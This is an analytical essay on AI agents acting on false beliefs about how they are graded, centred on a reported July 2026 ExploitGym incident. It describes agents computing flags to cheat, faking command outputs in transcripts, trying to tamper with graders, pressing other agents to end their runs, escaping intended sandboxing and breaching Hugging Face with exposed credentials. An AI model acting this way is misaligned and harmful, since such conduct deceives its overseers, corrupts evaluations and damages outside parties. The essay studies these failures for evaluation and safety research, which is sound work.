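# Mistaken beliefs about graders: why AI agents work for things an evaluation does not reward

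## What is a mistaken belief about a grader, and how does it differ from reward hacking?

In July 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents through a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work because they believed those records would be read as part of the scoring. OpenAI let outside researchers study the episode. According to their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI was running no such check, so even a perfect forgery would not have raised the agents' scores.

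### Evaluations and graders

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands and edit files, and it works through a task in many steps with little human help. In an agent evaluation, someone gives the agent a task in a controlled environment and measures the result. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, says that developers, users and independent evaluators rely on such measurements, partly to follow trends in what models can do. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident (2026) gives a narrower purpose for ExploitGym, which is to learn before a model's release how well it can hack, and so which safeguards it needs.

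A grader is the program, model or person that scores an agent's run. Many graders make only an outcome check, which tests the final answer. For a coding task, the outcome check is often a set of unit tests, small programs that each test one behaviour of the code. For a hacking task, it is often a check that the agent has submitted the correct flag, a secret string that proves it broke into the target. *PACEbench* (2025), a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) for hacking skills, puts a freshly generated flag in a file or database entry on the target machine. It does this because a program can compare strings without any dispute about what counts as success, and because a model that hallucinates a break-in has no string to submit.

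A flag does not show how the agent got it, so the evaluator also needs a process check, a test of how the agent reached its answer. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that checks both the flag and the process. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent is given a known weakness in real software and must produce a working attack that uses it. Capturing the flag is necessary but not sufficient for success. A second AI agent, the judge, reviews the whole run, the task materials and everything the first agent produced, then decides whether the attack used the given weakness or succeeded through an easier one or a copied public exploit. *CyberBinGym* (2026), a newer benchmark in which agents get programs without their source code, also gives no credit for an attack based on a matching flag alone.

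A process check usually uses the transcript, which is the record of the agent's actions and their outputs. Some transcripts include the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. People can usually, but not always, read that text, according to *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

Some evaluation tasks are impossible to solve in the permitted way, usually because the designers made a mistake, so an agent can score on them only by a route that nobody intended. An organisation that runs a benchmark may also use its own local configuration to score it, rather than the published protocol in the benchmark's paper. OpenAI's local configuration in July, for example, left out the judge. An agent may well have read the paper, but it has no comparable way to look up the configuration.

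### Why a score matters to a model

Developers train many models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) compares the risk of this process to "teaching to the test", which improves exam results without improving the education. OpenAI's incident report describes an agent that had to recreate a software library during training without seeing the original. The agent found a way into where the original was stored and copied it into its submission. It received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour.

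Over many such rounds, a model may learn something more general than any one trick. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. In one of their examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model, a snapshot from late in a training run focused on capabilities, reasons about the grader and answers 4.

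The word "believes" matters in that definition because a reward-seeking model acts on its own theory of the grader, which may be false.

### The definition

Let G be the scoring rule actually in force, and B the rule that the agent believes in. Take a run r that contains some action a, and compare it with r₀, the run as it would have gone without that action. The action is unrewarded, and a false belief about the grader drove it, when the agent took it because of B and

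- the action cost something, such as time, computing budget, a damaged file or harm to somebody outside the test;
- B(r) > B(r₀), so the action would have paid if the agent had been right;
- G(r) = G(r₀), so it did not pay.

"Belief" here means that the agent's actions, and often its chain of thought, make sense only on the assumption that B is the rule. It implies nothing about whether the agent has an inner life. The agent does not have to be certain. If it thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a hidden reviewer, B(r) is an expected score, and a precaution that takes little effort can still look worthwhile, although at those odds "a bad bet" describes the action better than "a mistake". A false belief can also be reasonable, since an agent that trusts a published protocol may be drawing the best conclusion its evidence allows.

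In an invented example, a programmer asks an agent to repair a function that misreads dates. The grader only runs twelve unit tests. The agent gets all twelve to pass, but its commit history (the log of saved changes) still shows an early attempt in which it typed in the expected answers by hand. The agent assumes a reviewer model will read the log and fail it for that, so it spends ten more minutes rewriting the log to remove the attempt. Under B, the grader the agent believes in, the run scores 1 with the rewrite and 0 without it. Under G, the actual grader, it scores 1 either way. The rewrite wastes ten minutes and erases a record the programmer might have wanted.

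If the reviewer model did exist, the same rewrite would turn a fail into a pass and count as reward hacking. Suppose instead that there is no reviewer and the agent botches the rewrite, losing the repaired function along with the log. G drops to 0, so acting on the false belief has lost the agent the score it was trying to protect. That outcome falls outside the equality in the definition, but it has the same cause. Withholding an answer the grader would have accepted, as the ExploitGym agents did with flags they had obtained by a shortcut, also falls outside the equality.

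### Reward hacking, the older idea

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes reward hacking as exploiting an easy solution that formally maximises the designer's objective but perverts its intent. It treats reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. In its hypothetical example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a real case, in which an agent played a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players without having to finish the race.

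Related terms soon followed. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses "reward tampering" only for improper influence on the process that produces the reward, not for exploiting a badly written rule. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues used the title phrase for behaviour that meets the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, and had collected around 60 examples. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but they rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, and the arm got the reward by flipping the red block over.

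Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy π is a way of behaving, and J(π) is the total reward it can expect. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Suppose a robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns 1 point, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0. By the owner's true values, cleaning the bedroom and kitchen is better, by 2 points to 1. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a different threshold, under which an agent is reward hacking when it optimises a plausible stand-in for the true goal and does worse by that goal than a base policy, such as typical human driving.

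These accounts all concern the gap between what the designers want and what G rewards, and none includes B. The inequality of Skalse and colleagues shows this omission precisely. With B and G in its two slots, we can compare the run with the rewritten commit log to the run without it. B ranks one above the other, while G scores them equally. The two rules are hackable in the formal sense only if they rank some pair of runs in opposite orders, so this pair does not make them hackable.

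Early work on reward hacking may have left out the agent's beliefs about the grader because, as Amodei and colleagues observed, most reinforcement-learning work assumes that an agent experiences its reward directly. In the boat-racing example, hitting a target added points, and training would have given the agent no reason to keep a manoeuvre that earned nothing. A language-model agent in an evaluation typically sees no score while it works. It has to infer the rule from its instructions, from documents and from whatever training taught it about graders in general, and it can be wrong. Amodei and colleagues did have a separate category for harm that arises when the objective is right but the system's beliefs are not. An agent with a mistaken belief about its grader is pursuing reward, as in reward hacking, but it goes wrong because of a false belief, as in that other category.

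### Four neighbours

In successful reward hacking, the action raises the score. The agent that copied the hidden library is an example, because it would otherwise have had to write the library itself to get the reward.

Over-compliance is a much milder case, in which an agent adds headings, comments or extra tests because it supposes that a grader likes them, though nobody scores them. Højmark and colleagues discuss a model that comes to believe graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, and starts to write them. The logic is the same as in the commit-log case, but the habit does almost no harm, so the two cases differ only in degree. Such habits are also weak evidence of a belief about a grader because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, the model may have concluded that the user wants comprehensions too.

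An agent can understand the scoring perfectly and still be mistaken about scope, meaning where the exercise ends. For example, an agent with permission to attack a practice server might follow a link to a company's live machine and attack that too, believing it is part of the exercise. When AISI asked models about actions that had broken the rules of its hacking tests, they often described the actions as allowed, and AISI thinks genuine misunderstanding may be part of the reason. The July agents did not make this mistake, since METR found that they recognised their attack on an outside company, Hugging Face, as out of scope.

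Goal misgeneralisation doesn't require any belief about the grader. Højmark and colleagues recall a game-playing agent whose trainers rewarded it for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and which learned to run right. An agent with that aim would keep running right even if the trainers moved the coin or changed the scoring. This can be hard to distinguish from a mistaken belief about the grader. A model that tidies every commit log because tidy logs happened to accompany success in training would produce the same logs as one that believes a reviewer will penalise untidy ones.

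### Why "reward-hacking-style" fits

Strictly speaking, an action that earns nothing is not reward hacking. OpenAI's report defines the term as reaching an outcome "that earns reward" in an unintended way, but it also discusses the agents' attempts to tamper with their outputs and logs under that heading. This looser usage is defensible because it classifies behaviour by motive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants high reward on the current episode, which can be true even if the AI is wrong about where the reward comes from.

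The motive matters because it predicts what the agent would do if somebody corrected its mistake. An over-complying agent will probably drop its headings if it learns that nobody reads them. But if a reward-seeking agent learns that nobody reads its transcript, it may stop forging the transcript and just submit the stolen answer. As METR understands it, the ExploitGym agents could have cheated successfully this way. Because of their false belief, they didn't attempt this ordinary reward hack and instead put extraordinary effort into disguising their cheating.

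"Failed reward hacking" would be a less exact name for a mistaken belief about a grader, because it also describes an agent that tries to fool a real judge and gets caught. That agent gains nothing either, but it understood the grader correctly and only its trick was poor. The remedies also differ, since reward hacking calls for a better judge and a mistaken belief calls for changing what the agent believes or wants.

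### What a table of scores leaves out

If a hundred agents pass the tests on the date-repair task and forty of them also rewrite their commit logs, the results table has a hundred identical entries. It follows from the definition that when G(r) = G(r₀), no analysis of scores can separate the forty from the rest, however many runs the evaluator collects. Time and token counts may show that some agents did extra work, but not what the work was for.

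Behaviour can also fail to show which goal a model is pursuing. Apollo Research, whose staff ran the study of reward-seeking with OpenAI, notes that a model trying to satisfy the grader and a model pursuing the intended goal act identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They behave differently only where the grader, or the model's idea of the grader, departs from what the designers want.

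An evaluator therefore needs the transcript, evidence of what the agent believed, and the true scoring rule, and different people may hold these. AISI uses an automated monitor that reads whole runs and marks actions that break a task's rules. Such a monitor could catch an agent falsifying its log, but whether the falsification could have raised the agent's score depends on G. A reader who assumed that OpenAI had followed the published protocol would have thought the July transcripts showed an attempt to defeat a real judge, because only someone who knew the local configuration could tell that there was no judge.

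## What did the ExploitGym agents believe in July 2026, and what was true?

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July 2026. It had paused some of them after finding that agents in an earlier round of ExploitGym had taken control of Artifactory, the internal server from which its agents download software packages. Those agents had used the server to leave each other messages. OpenAI replaced the server, which erased the messages, and blocked the route the agents had taken to administrator access. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet recognised that the agents had a message board or why it mattered.

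### The new runs and the message board

The new runs involved tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, some with enough compute to work for days. OpenAI meant to isolate each agent in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the internet and other agents, but all of them could reach the new Artifactory server. According to METR, about 95 percent of the agents in the incident ran on an unreleased research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to collaborate with other agents, among other things. Both models ran without the filters that normally block hacking requests.

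Agents began exchanging messages through the server on the afternoon of 8 July (all times are UTC). Around 23:00 that day, an agent that later took the name PHASEONE10841 from its task started what became the main board. It had worked out that its task was impossible, because the target program discarded the output of the bug it had to exploit. It could see that other agents were using the same server, so it asked them for ideas.

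Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents had also taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### A correct flag and an imagined judge

Within an hour of the first message on the main board, one agent posted a theory of how ExploitGym generates its flags. If the theory was right, any agent could calculate its flag without attacking its target. Another agent later extracted the real flag from its target and found that it matched the calculated one. METR estimates that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours.

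They thought it was useless on its own. After reading the ExploitGym paper, they expected its judge to search their transcripts, probably for the first place where the flag appeared. They called this kind of grader "causal" because it would look at how the agent had got the flag. On the morning of 9 July, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget joined the board and soon became the main coordinator. PHASEONE10841 told it that the board already knew how to calculate flags, but that the grader was "STRICT_CAUSAL".

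As METR understands it, OpenAI had left that judge out, so the flag alone would have been enough to pass. The agents held several other beliefs about the scoring, some better founded than others.

| What agents believed | What was true |
|---|---|
| The calculated flag was correct. | It was, at least for the target on which an agent compared it with the real one. |
| A model would read the transcript and fail a flag won the wrong way. | As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such model. |
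| An agent that had already seen its calculated flag could not pass unless it hid the fact. | It could have submitted the flag and passed. |
| Log files inside an agent's own container might influence the grader (some agents, with doubts). | No grader used them. METR guesses that a judge, had there been one, would have read the real transcript, which OpenAI recorded by other means. |
| Hugging Face might host part of the grader or the target programs (some agents). | The agents that went looking for the targets found no connection. |

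The second row matters most, and it rests mainly on METR's account. METR calls it "our understanding", and OpenAI's technical report does not state whether a model read the July transcripts. OpenAI does mention the logs that "our graders or monitors ultimately see", which could suggest that something read them, but this may refer to its graders in general. METR is probably right, because OpenAI reviewed several drafts of METR's report and sent corrections, and could easily have corrected a false claim about how it scored its own test. However, neither report reproduces the configuration.

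The argument's other step is that the calculated flags would have satisfied the outcome check. The agents had their own evidence for this, and one of them, shortly before submitting, put its confidence in the calculated flag at more than 90 percent. It had much weaker grounds for believing there was a strict judge, because nobody on the board had seen one operate.

The agents did not claim to know exactly how the scoring worked, and they worked hard to find out. But they expected a submission to end the run, so an agent couldn't try the calculated flag and carry on if it failed.

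### "Poisoned" agents

Suppose an agent calculated its flag on 9 July and found a way to stage a convincing break-in a day later. The judge it imagined would still find the flag in the earlier transcript entry and fail the run. Agents in this position called themselves "poisoned".

The actual rule only required a poisoned agent to submit the flag it had seen, but the agent believed that seeing the flag had ruined its chances unless someone found a way to undo what had happened.

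Some agents therefore avoided seeing their own flags and sometimes warned newcomers to do the same. On 9 July, an agent that had not yet seen its flag asked whether a new technique for faking command output could stage a flag capture. The agent that had publicised the technique replied that it could, but recommended testing it on a harmless marker first, because a failed attempt might show the other agent its flag. Agents on the board considered an unpoisoned agent more valuable, although the flag was the one piece of information an agent needed.

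Being poisoned also made an agent more willing to join risky experiments. Several of the board's projects needed an agent to try something that could crash its run, disable its tools or permanently cut off its access to the target. The coordinator appointed long-running agents as recruiters, and they looked for agents with little budget left and talked them into volunteering.

One recruit, KAM1196A, promised to run an experiment of this kind, then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent urged it to go ahead, arguing that a poisoned agent had no score to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A was reluctant to give up its remaining budget, but it reasoned that seeing the flag early had made its own run less valuable, and it decided to keep its promise. METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

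METR pieced the request together from two fragments and is not sure it did so correctly. The request appears to be for KAM1196A to finish with a deliberately wrong flag instead of the calculated one. If that reading is right, KAM1196A was preparing to submit a failing answer even though it could have submitted a passing one.

Another poisoned agent still had a very large budget when others asked it to end its run for an experiment on the grader. It worried at first about giving up its chance, but then decided that its prospects might already be close to zero and that the sacrifice was rational. METR found this case late in its investigation and could not tell how the experiment went.

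Agents also accepted such risks for reasons other than poisoning. Some volunteers had little budget left anyway, and many wrote in their chains of thought that they wanted to help the others. One agent with little budget left agreed to test whether it could force its container to reset. It announced the test but never reported back, and its transcript ends soon afterwards. METR doesn't count the agents that ended their own runs because they thought they were poisoned, so it is unknown how many passing positions agents lost because of this false belief.

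### Making a calculated flag look earned

The coordinator directed agents to alter the target programs, alter the records of their runs, and interfere with the grading process. METR believes this work accounted for most of the activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face began. It estimates that the coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator.

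The agents made technical progress. They built altered versions of many target programs, though METR never saw them get one into use. They also learned to make a transcript show a false output for a command. METR found such outputs in at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 percent. These were all small tests and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. It found no agent that had changed an entry already in its transcript, which the poisoned agents needed to do.

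Some of these experiments may have ended agents' runs. One transcript ends about 22 seconds after the agent first faked an output. On the evening of 9 July, an agent told the others to stop a test because the volunteers had gone silent. METR found that seven agents had stopped running within the previous five minutes, but did not confirm that the test had stopped them.

Many more agents showed interest in tampering with transcripts than succeeded at it. An AI classifier found clear interest in at least 20 percent of the agents. METR thinks this figure is too low, because the classifier seems to have applied a narrow definition. Earlier estimates, which also counted some other kinds of tampering with the grader, were around 50 percent.

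The agents worried that a judge would read their actions, but they showed no interest in disguising their chains of thought, where they discussed the deception openly. If the judge they feared had seen the full transcript, it could have read those too, and some of their forgeries might have failed. METR is not sure why the agents ignored this, but suggests that training may have taught them not to worry about graders reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, or that they may have picked up the assumption from the ExploitGym paper or from general knowledge of graders.

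Some agents took precautions they expected to be useless. One poisoned agent considered deleting the message files it could reach in its container. It thought the grader would probably still see the original record, but reasoned that "perhaps deletion helps".

The agents on the board came closest to observing the real grader when some of them submitted and left small scripts running to report on the grading. One agent, recruited early on 11 July and given technical help by several others, sent back the beginning of the command that started the grader. The coordinator had hoped for more, ideally to learn whether an agent that submitted had passed. A single message reporting that an openly submitted, calculated flag had passed would have refuted the theory of a strict judge, but METR describes no such message.

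### From the message board to Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search for information. At about 08:00 on 9 July, PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face. It held records of another AI model's attempts at CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. PHASEONE10841 thought the records might be useful and asked the board whether anyone had login credentials.

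On the morning of 10 July, an agent named 38148c found working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the public internet. It posted them to the board. Agents spent the rest of the day trying to open accounts and asking for access to private datasets. At about 04:40 on 11 July, the same agent found a way to make one of Hugging Face's servers return private files. Other agents reproduced the method within hours, and the share of the board involved in the attack rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent.

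At around 16:00 that day, another agent got Hugging Face's servers to run its own commands, which gave the agents much deeper access. OpenAI reports that its agents eventually ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from a single worker to administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters.

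The coordinator from the earlier projects assigned some tasks in the attack but did not lead it. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems helped serve the ExploitGym targets, which would let the agents swap in their easier versions. It recognised that this was unlikely, and the agents it sent to look found nothing. METR could not work out why some agents thought there was a connection.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time. They included the agent that had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers and had since become one of the attack's main coordinators. The rest continued for another day and copied some of the company's source code. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

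### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

METR looked at the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the peak hour, between about 08:00 and 09:00 on 11 July. It had AI agents label every reason for joining that appeared in each transcript. An agent could have several reasons, so the numbers add up to far more than 100.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
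| A solution to the task, or records of other runs from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labelling agent also picked a primary motive for each transcript. For about 60 percent of the agents, it was to understand the grader or obtain its source code, and for about 30 percent, it was to find solutions or records of other runs.

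On this evidence, METR concludes that most agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the grader, and that stealing answers came second. But the two motives overlap heavily. Of the 100 agents, 97 showed one and 89 showed the other, so at least 86 must have shown both. Choosing a primary motive for those agents is a matter of judgement. METR had an AI do it and did not have time to check its labels carefully.

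Records of other runs are especially hard to classify. A record of a successful run would show an agent how somebody had solved the task and might also show what the grader had accepted. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers hoped to find earlier attempts at its exact task. It thought they could contain new ideas even if they had all failed. It also thought that its large budget allowed it to help others. METR found that many agents had no clear account of how the attack would help them, only a general hope of finding something interesting.

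The sample is also limited because all 100 agents joined after the first breakthrough, when hundreds of others were already talking about Hugging Face. Their reasons may differ from those of the few agents that started the search for credentials, or of those that joined after the bigger breakthrough that afternoon. The figure of 97 is high enough that correcting a moderate number of labelling errors would still leave most of the sample interested in the grader, but the split between 60 and 30 percent is much less secure.

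### How OpenAI's account differs

In its first public statement on the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) offered an explanation for the attack and promised a technical report. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI described the models as breaking through both companies' systems to look for a solution to the evaluation problem. OpenAI made the statement before METR began its investigation.

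OpenAI kept the same emphasis in its August technical report, writing that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and had inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. OpenAI described the agents' tampering with their outputs and logs as a separate example of cheating, not as a reason for attacking Hugging Face. METR published its report the same day without having seen OpenAI's, so neither report is a direct response to the other.

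Both accounts describe agents trying to get a passing score by improper means. METR's table largely supports OpenAI's account, since 89 of the 100 agents were interested in solutions or other runs. The accounts disagree about which aim mattered more, and OpenAI leaves out the aim that METR ranks first.

The answer to an ExploitGym task is a flag, which the board could already calculate. The agents still lacked a working attack through the specified weakness, and a solution would have given them one. An agent that trusted its calculated flag would want such an attack for its score only if it thought somebody would check how it had won the flag. For an agent like that, the search for solutions and the search for information about the grader both followed from that false belief. The argument doesn't cover agents that doubted the calculated flags or hadn't heard of them.

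An earlier episode also supports OpenAI's simpler explanation. On 13 May, during a training run, an OpenAI agent needed a protein database file that was missing from its task. It guessed that the file might have come from Hugging Face and used a publicly exposed user token to look for it there. OpenAI's description of the episode doesn't mention a theory about a judge. OpenAI's agents were evidently capable of using other people's credentials on Hugging Face just to find a file they needed for a task.

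A correct belief about the grader would have removed the main stated motive of about 60 percent of the agents in METR's sample, if the labels are right. It would also have given every agent with a calculated flag an easy way to finish. The attack would probably have been much smaller, though some intrusions might still have happened. Nobody has rerun the test with the agents correctly informed.

OpenAI and METR also differ over the altered records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but METR found false command outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be true. The agents interfered with the tools before the results reached the transcript, so the log may have accurately recorded what the tool returned, even though that output was false. Or OpenAI's graders and monitors may use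 a different record. METR guesses that a judge would have read the same kind of transcript that METR received. If so, a judge could have seen false outputs in the July runs, though the transcripts also showed the steps the agents took to set up the deception.

### What the agents finally submitted

METR did not carefully investigate what the agents handed in when their budgets ran out. Its searches found less submission activity than it expected, partly because many important runs stopped suddenly and partly because some transcripts are missing their endings.

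It is therefore unclear how many points the agents lost because of the false belief. An agent near the end of its budget had little to lose by submitting a calculated flag, even if it expected a judge to reject it. The agent that was more than 90 percent confident in its flag removed a risky script from its container a few minutes before submitting, because it did not want to endanger its result. It may well have submitted the calculated flag, though METR does not report its submission. Any agent that did so would presumably have passed, and OpenAI's scores would have counted the run as a successful attack. For such agents, the false belief would have delayed a successful cheat by hours or days but not prevented it.

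The agents that stopped together at about 01:30 on 12 July probably never got that far. METR thinks an outside process killed them, because so many stopped at once and METR had not seen them discussing a shared deadline. The group included large parts of two batches that had started at different times, which also makes an ordinary budget limit less likely. But METR did not examine the ends of these transcripts and does not know what the process was. OpenAI's timeline of the incident, which gives most events to the minute, has no entry for it.

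## Did the agents misread the rules, or were the rules misstated?

For the ExploitGym paper, Wang and colleagues built a judge of the kind the agents feared, and every success they report there had to pass its review. The agents could have formed their false belief by misreading that paper, by reading it correctly and assuming that OpenAI followed it, or by trusting the instructions that came with their tasks.

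### The scoring rule in the paper

Wang and colleagues count captured flags and successes separately. An agent captures a flag by submitting the correct string, but it succeeds only if it also "passes an agent-as-a-judge evaluation". The judge reads the full transcript to check whether the attack used the assigned weakness.

In most of the paper's experiments, two AI models judged each run. GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI and Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, which are both programs for running coding agents. The judges agreed on 294 of 313 runs, and people decided the other 19. To check the judges, two of the paper's authors labelled 59 runs by hand and set aside one that neither could decide. On the other 58, GPT-5.5 matched the human label every time and Claude matched it 56 times. Both times Claude was wrong, it gave credit for an attack on an unrelated bug.

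The judges' review is part of the score, though it can look like a later analysis because it happens after a run is over and covers only runs that captured a flag. It changes the score a great deal. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags and got credit for 120 successes, so it lost credit for more than two-fifths of its flags. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 and got credit for 157. An agent that read these numbers had good reason to take the judges seriously.

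### What OpenAI left out

As METR understands it, OpenAI's local configuration in July checked only whether the agent captured the flag. There is a respectable argument for this, partly drawn from the ExploitGym paper. Wang and colleagues consider an agent's ability to break in by another route an important sign of capability. Their main measure is still success through the assigned flaw, because real software often has several flaws, some easier to exploit, and because a fixed target allows a controlled comparison between agents. A company that wants to know how dangerous its model is may care less about which flaw the agent used, since the agent broke in either way. It is unknown whether OpenAI reasoned this way.

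Yan writes in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that most cybersecurity benchmarks evaluate outcomes, not methods, and he treats an automated audit of the transcripts as an optional addition. So an agent relying on general knowledge of hacking tests should have thought it quite possible that no grader would read its transcript.

A detail in the paper suggests that the procedure varied with who ran it. Anthropic helped produce the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and Claude Code was the only judge for those runs. The July runs also departed from the paper in a way that an agent could see. Wang and colleagues stopped most agents after two hours and gave two models six hours in one experiment, while some of the July agents had enough budget to run for days. This difference showed that OpenAI was not following the paper exactly, but it was weak evidence about the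 judge, because an evaluator can extend the time limit without changing the scoring.

But the agents had grounds to expect OpenAI to use the judge. Two OpenAI researchers co-wrote the paper, although their academic co-authors designed the benchmark and its methods. One of the two judges was an OpenAI model running in OpenAI's software, so OpenAI had what it needed to run the full procedure.

### The warning in the instructions

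According to METR, the agents' instructions also made clear that an agent should use only the specified weakness, and "claimed it would be failed for other approaches". If OpenAI did not check which approach an agent used, that claim about the scoring was false.

METR does not reproduce the wording, so it is unclear whether the instructions mentioned a judge or any other means of catching a shortcut. It is also unclear who wrote them. There may be an innocent explanation, which is that the warning was part of a prompt written for the complete benchmark and stayed in place when OpenAI dropped the judge. Wang and colleagues gave nearly all their agents the same prompt, but their paper does not include its text, so readers cannot check this by comparing the two prompts.

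A warning of this kind can also be a rule rather than a prediction. A teacher who announces that anyone who copies will fail is telling the class what counts as honest work, even if the teacher never checks for copying. Read this way, the instructions correctly described what OpenAI wanted and were wrong only about what it would enforce. The agents seem to have cared mainly about enforcement. METR found that they discussed the restriction extensively and went to enormous lengths to get around it.

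The rule left many agents no permitted way to pass. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that about 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. The paper acknowledges that such tasks may exist but gives no figure. An agent given one of these tasks could pass only by cheating, and it had reason to disguise the cheating only if it believed the warning.

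### Which source explains the belief?

The agents' theory of the grader had several parts, and they do not all have the same origin.

| What agents believed | In the ExploitGym paper? | In the instructions, as METR describes them? | True of the July runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack must use the specified weakness to pass. | Yes | Yes | No, as METR understands it |
| A model reads the transcript to check this. | Yes | Not mentioned | No, as METR understands it |
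| The model looks for the first place where the flag appears. | No | Not mentioned | No, since no model read the transcripts |
| The model reads actions but not reasoning. | No | Not mentioned | No, for the same reason |

The central claim about a judge accurately summarizes what Wang and colleagues did, so the case that the agents misread the paper rests on the last two rows. One other sign of loose reading is that messages on the agents' boards called the theory of how ExploitGym generates its flags "PAPER_CONFIRMED" or "PAPER-CONFIRMED", although the paper says only that each flag is dynamically generated. The agents may have meant the benchmark's code, which Huang notes is public, but the messages are too short to tell. The theory turned out to be correct, so at most the agents cited the wrong source.

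METR favours the explanation that the agents read the paper correctly and assumed that it applied to them. It repeatedly traces the belief to "their reading of the ExploitGym paper". On this account, the agents' mistake was to infer what OpenAI was doing in July from what the benchmark's developers did in their own experiments, an inference the paper could not support.

The case that the agents got their mistaken belief from the instructions is stronger than METR's emphasis suggests. Every agent received instructions with its task, but an agent had to find the paper for itself. The paper was also about other people's runs, not the agent's own. And OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet, so it presumably intended the instructions to be their only account of the scoring. Some of the reasoning METR reports fits this explanation, because it mentions the restriction but not a judge.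 One agent noted that an approach might produce the correct flag without using the vulnerability, and kept it as a backup in case the task was impossible.

Judging by these texts, misreading is the weakest explanation of the main belief. The instructions and the paper probably produced it together. An agent learned from the instructions that a shortcut would fail in its own run, and the paper described a tested method a grader could use to detect one. With only the instructions, an agent might have doubted that anything would detect a calculated flag, and with only the paper, it might have wondered whether OpenAI used the same procedure.

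If METR's summary of the instructions is accurate, the rules were misstated before any agent drew a conclusion from them. The agents' own mistake was to become too sure. It is harder to say how much each source contributed, because METR does not separate agents that had read the paper from those that knew only the instructions or had heard about the judge on the message board.

### The first appearance of the flag

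The paper includes no instruction for the judge to find where a flag first appears. When two of its authors labelled runs by hand, they asked whether the attack "reaches and triggers the intended vulnerable code path". The answer doesn't depend on when the agent first saw the flag.

The difference matters for the agents that called themselves poisoned. Suppose an agent calculates its flag on the first day, then breaks into its target through the specified weakness on the second. By the human reviewers' test, the attack is genuine and should count, even though the agents' theory implied that the run had already failed. An agent in this position that believed it could no longer succeed was wrong about OpenAI's configuration and probably also about the judge in the paper.

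The worry made sense for an agent with an impossible task, though. Such an agent could never produce a genuine attack, so any later flag capture would be staged, and a judge that read the whole transcript might well become suspicious on finding the same flag a day earlier. The agents seem to have first asked what would expose a faked capture, then applied the answer to every run in which the flag had appeared too soon. METR words this part of the theory cautiously, writing that the agents thought the model would "likely" search for the first mentions of the flag.

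### Actions but not reasoning

The agents wanted to hide their actions from the judge, yet they wrote freely about the deception in their chains of thought. METR had an AI classifier search all of its transcripts for agents that considered disguising their reasoning to fool the grader, and it found no evidence of this. One agent briefly mentioned its own reasoning, writing, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged? Yes transcript." The fragment is hard to interpret, but the agent may have been answering its own question.

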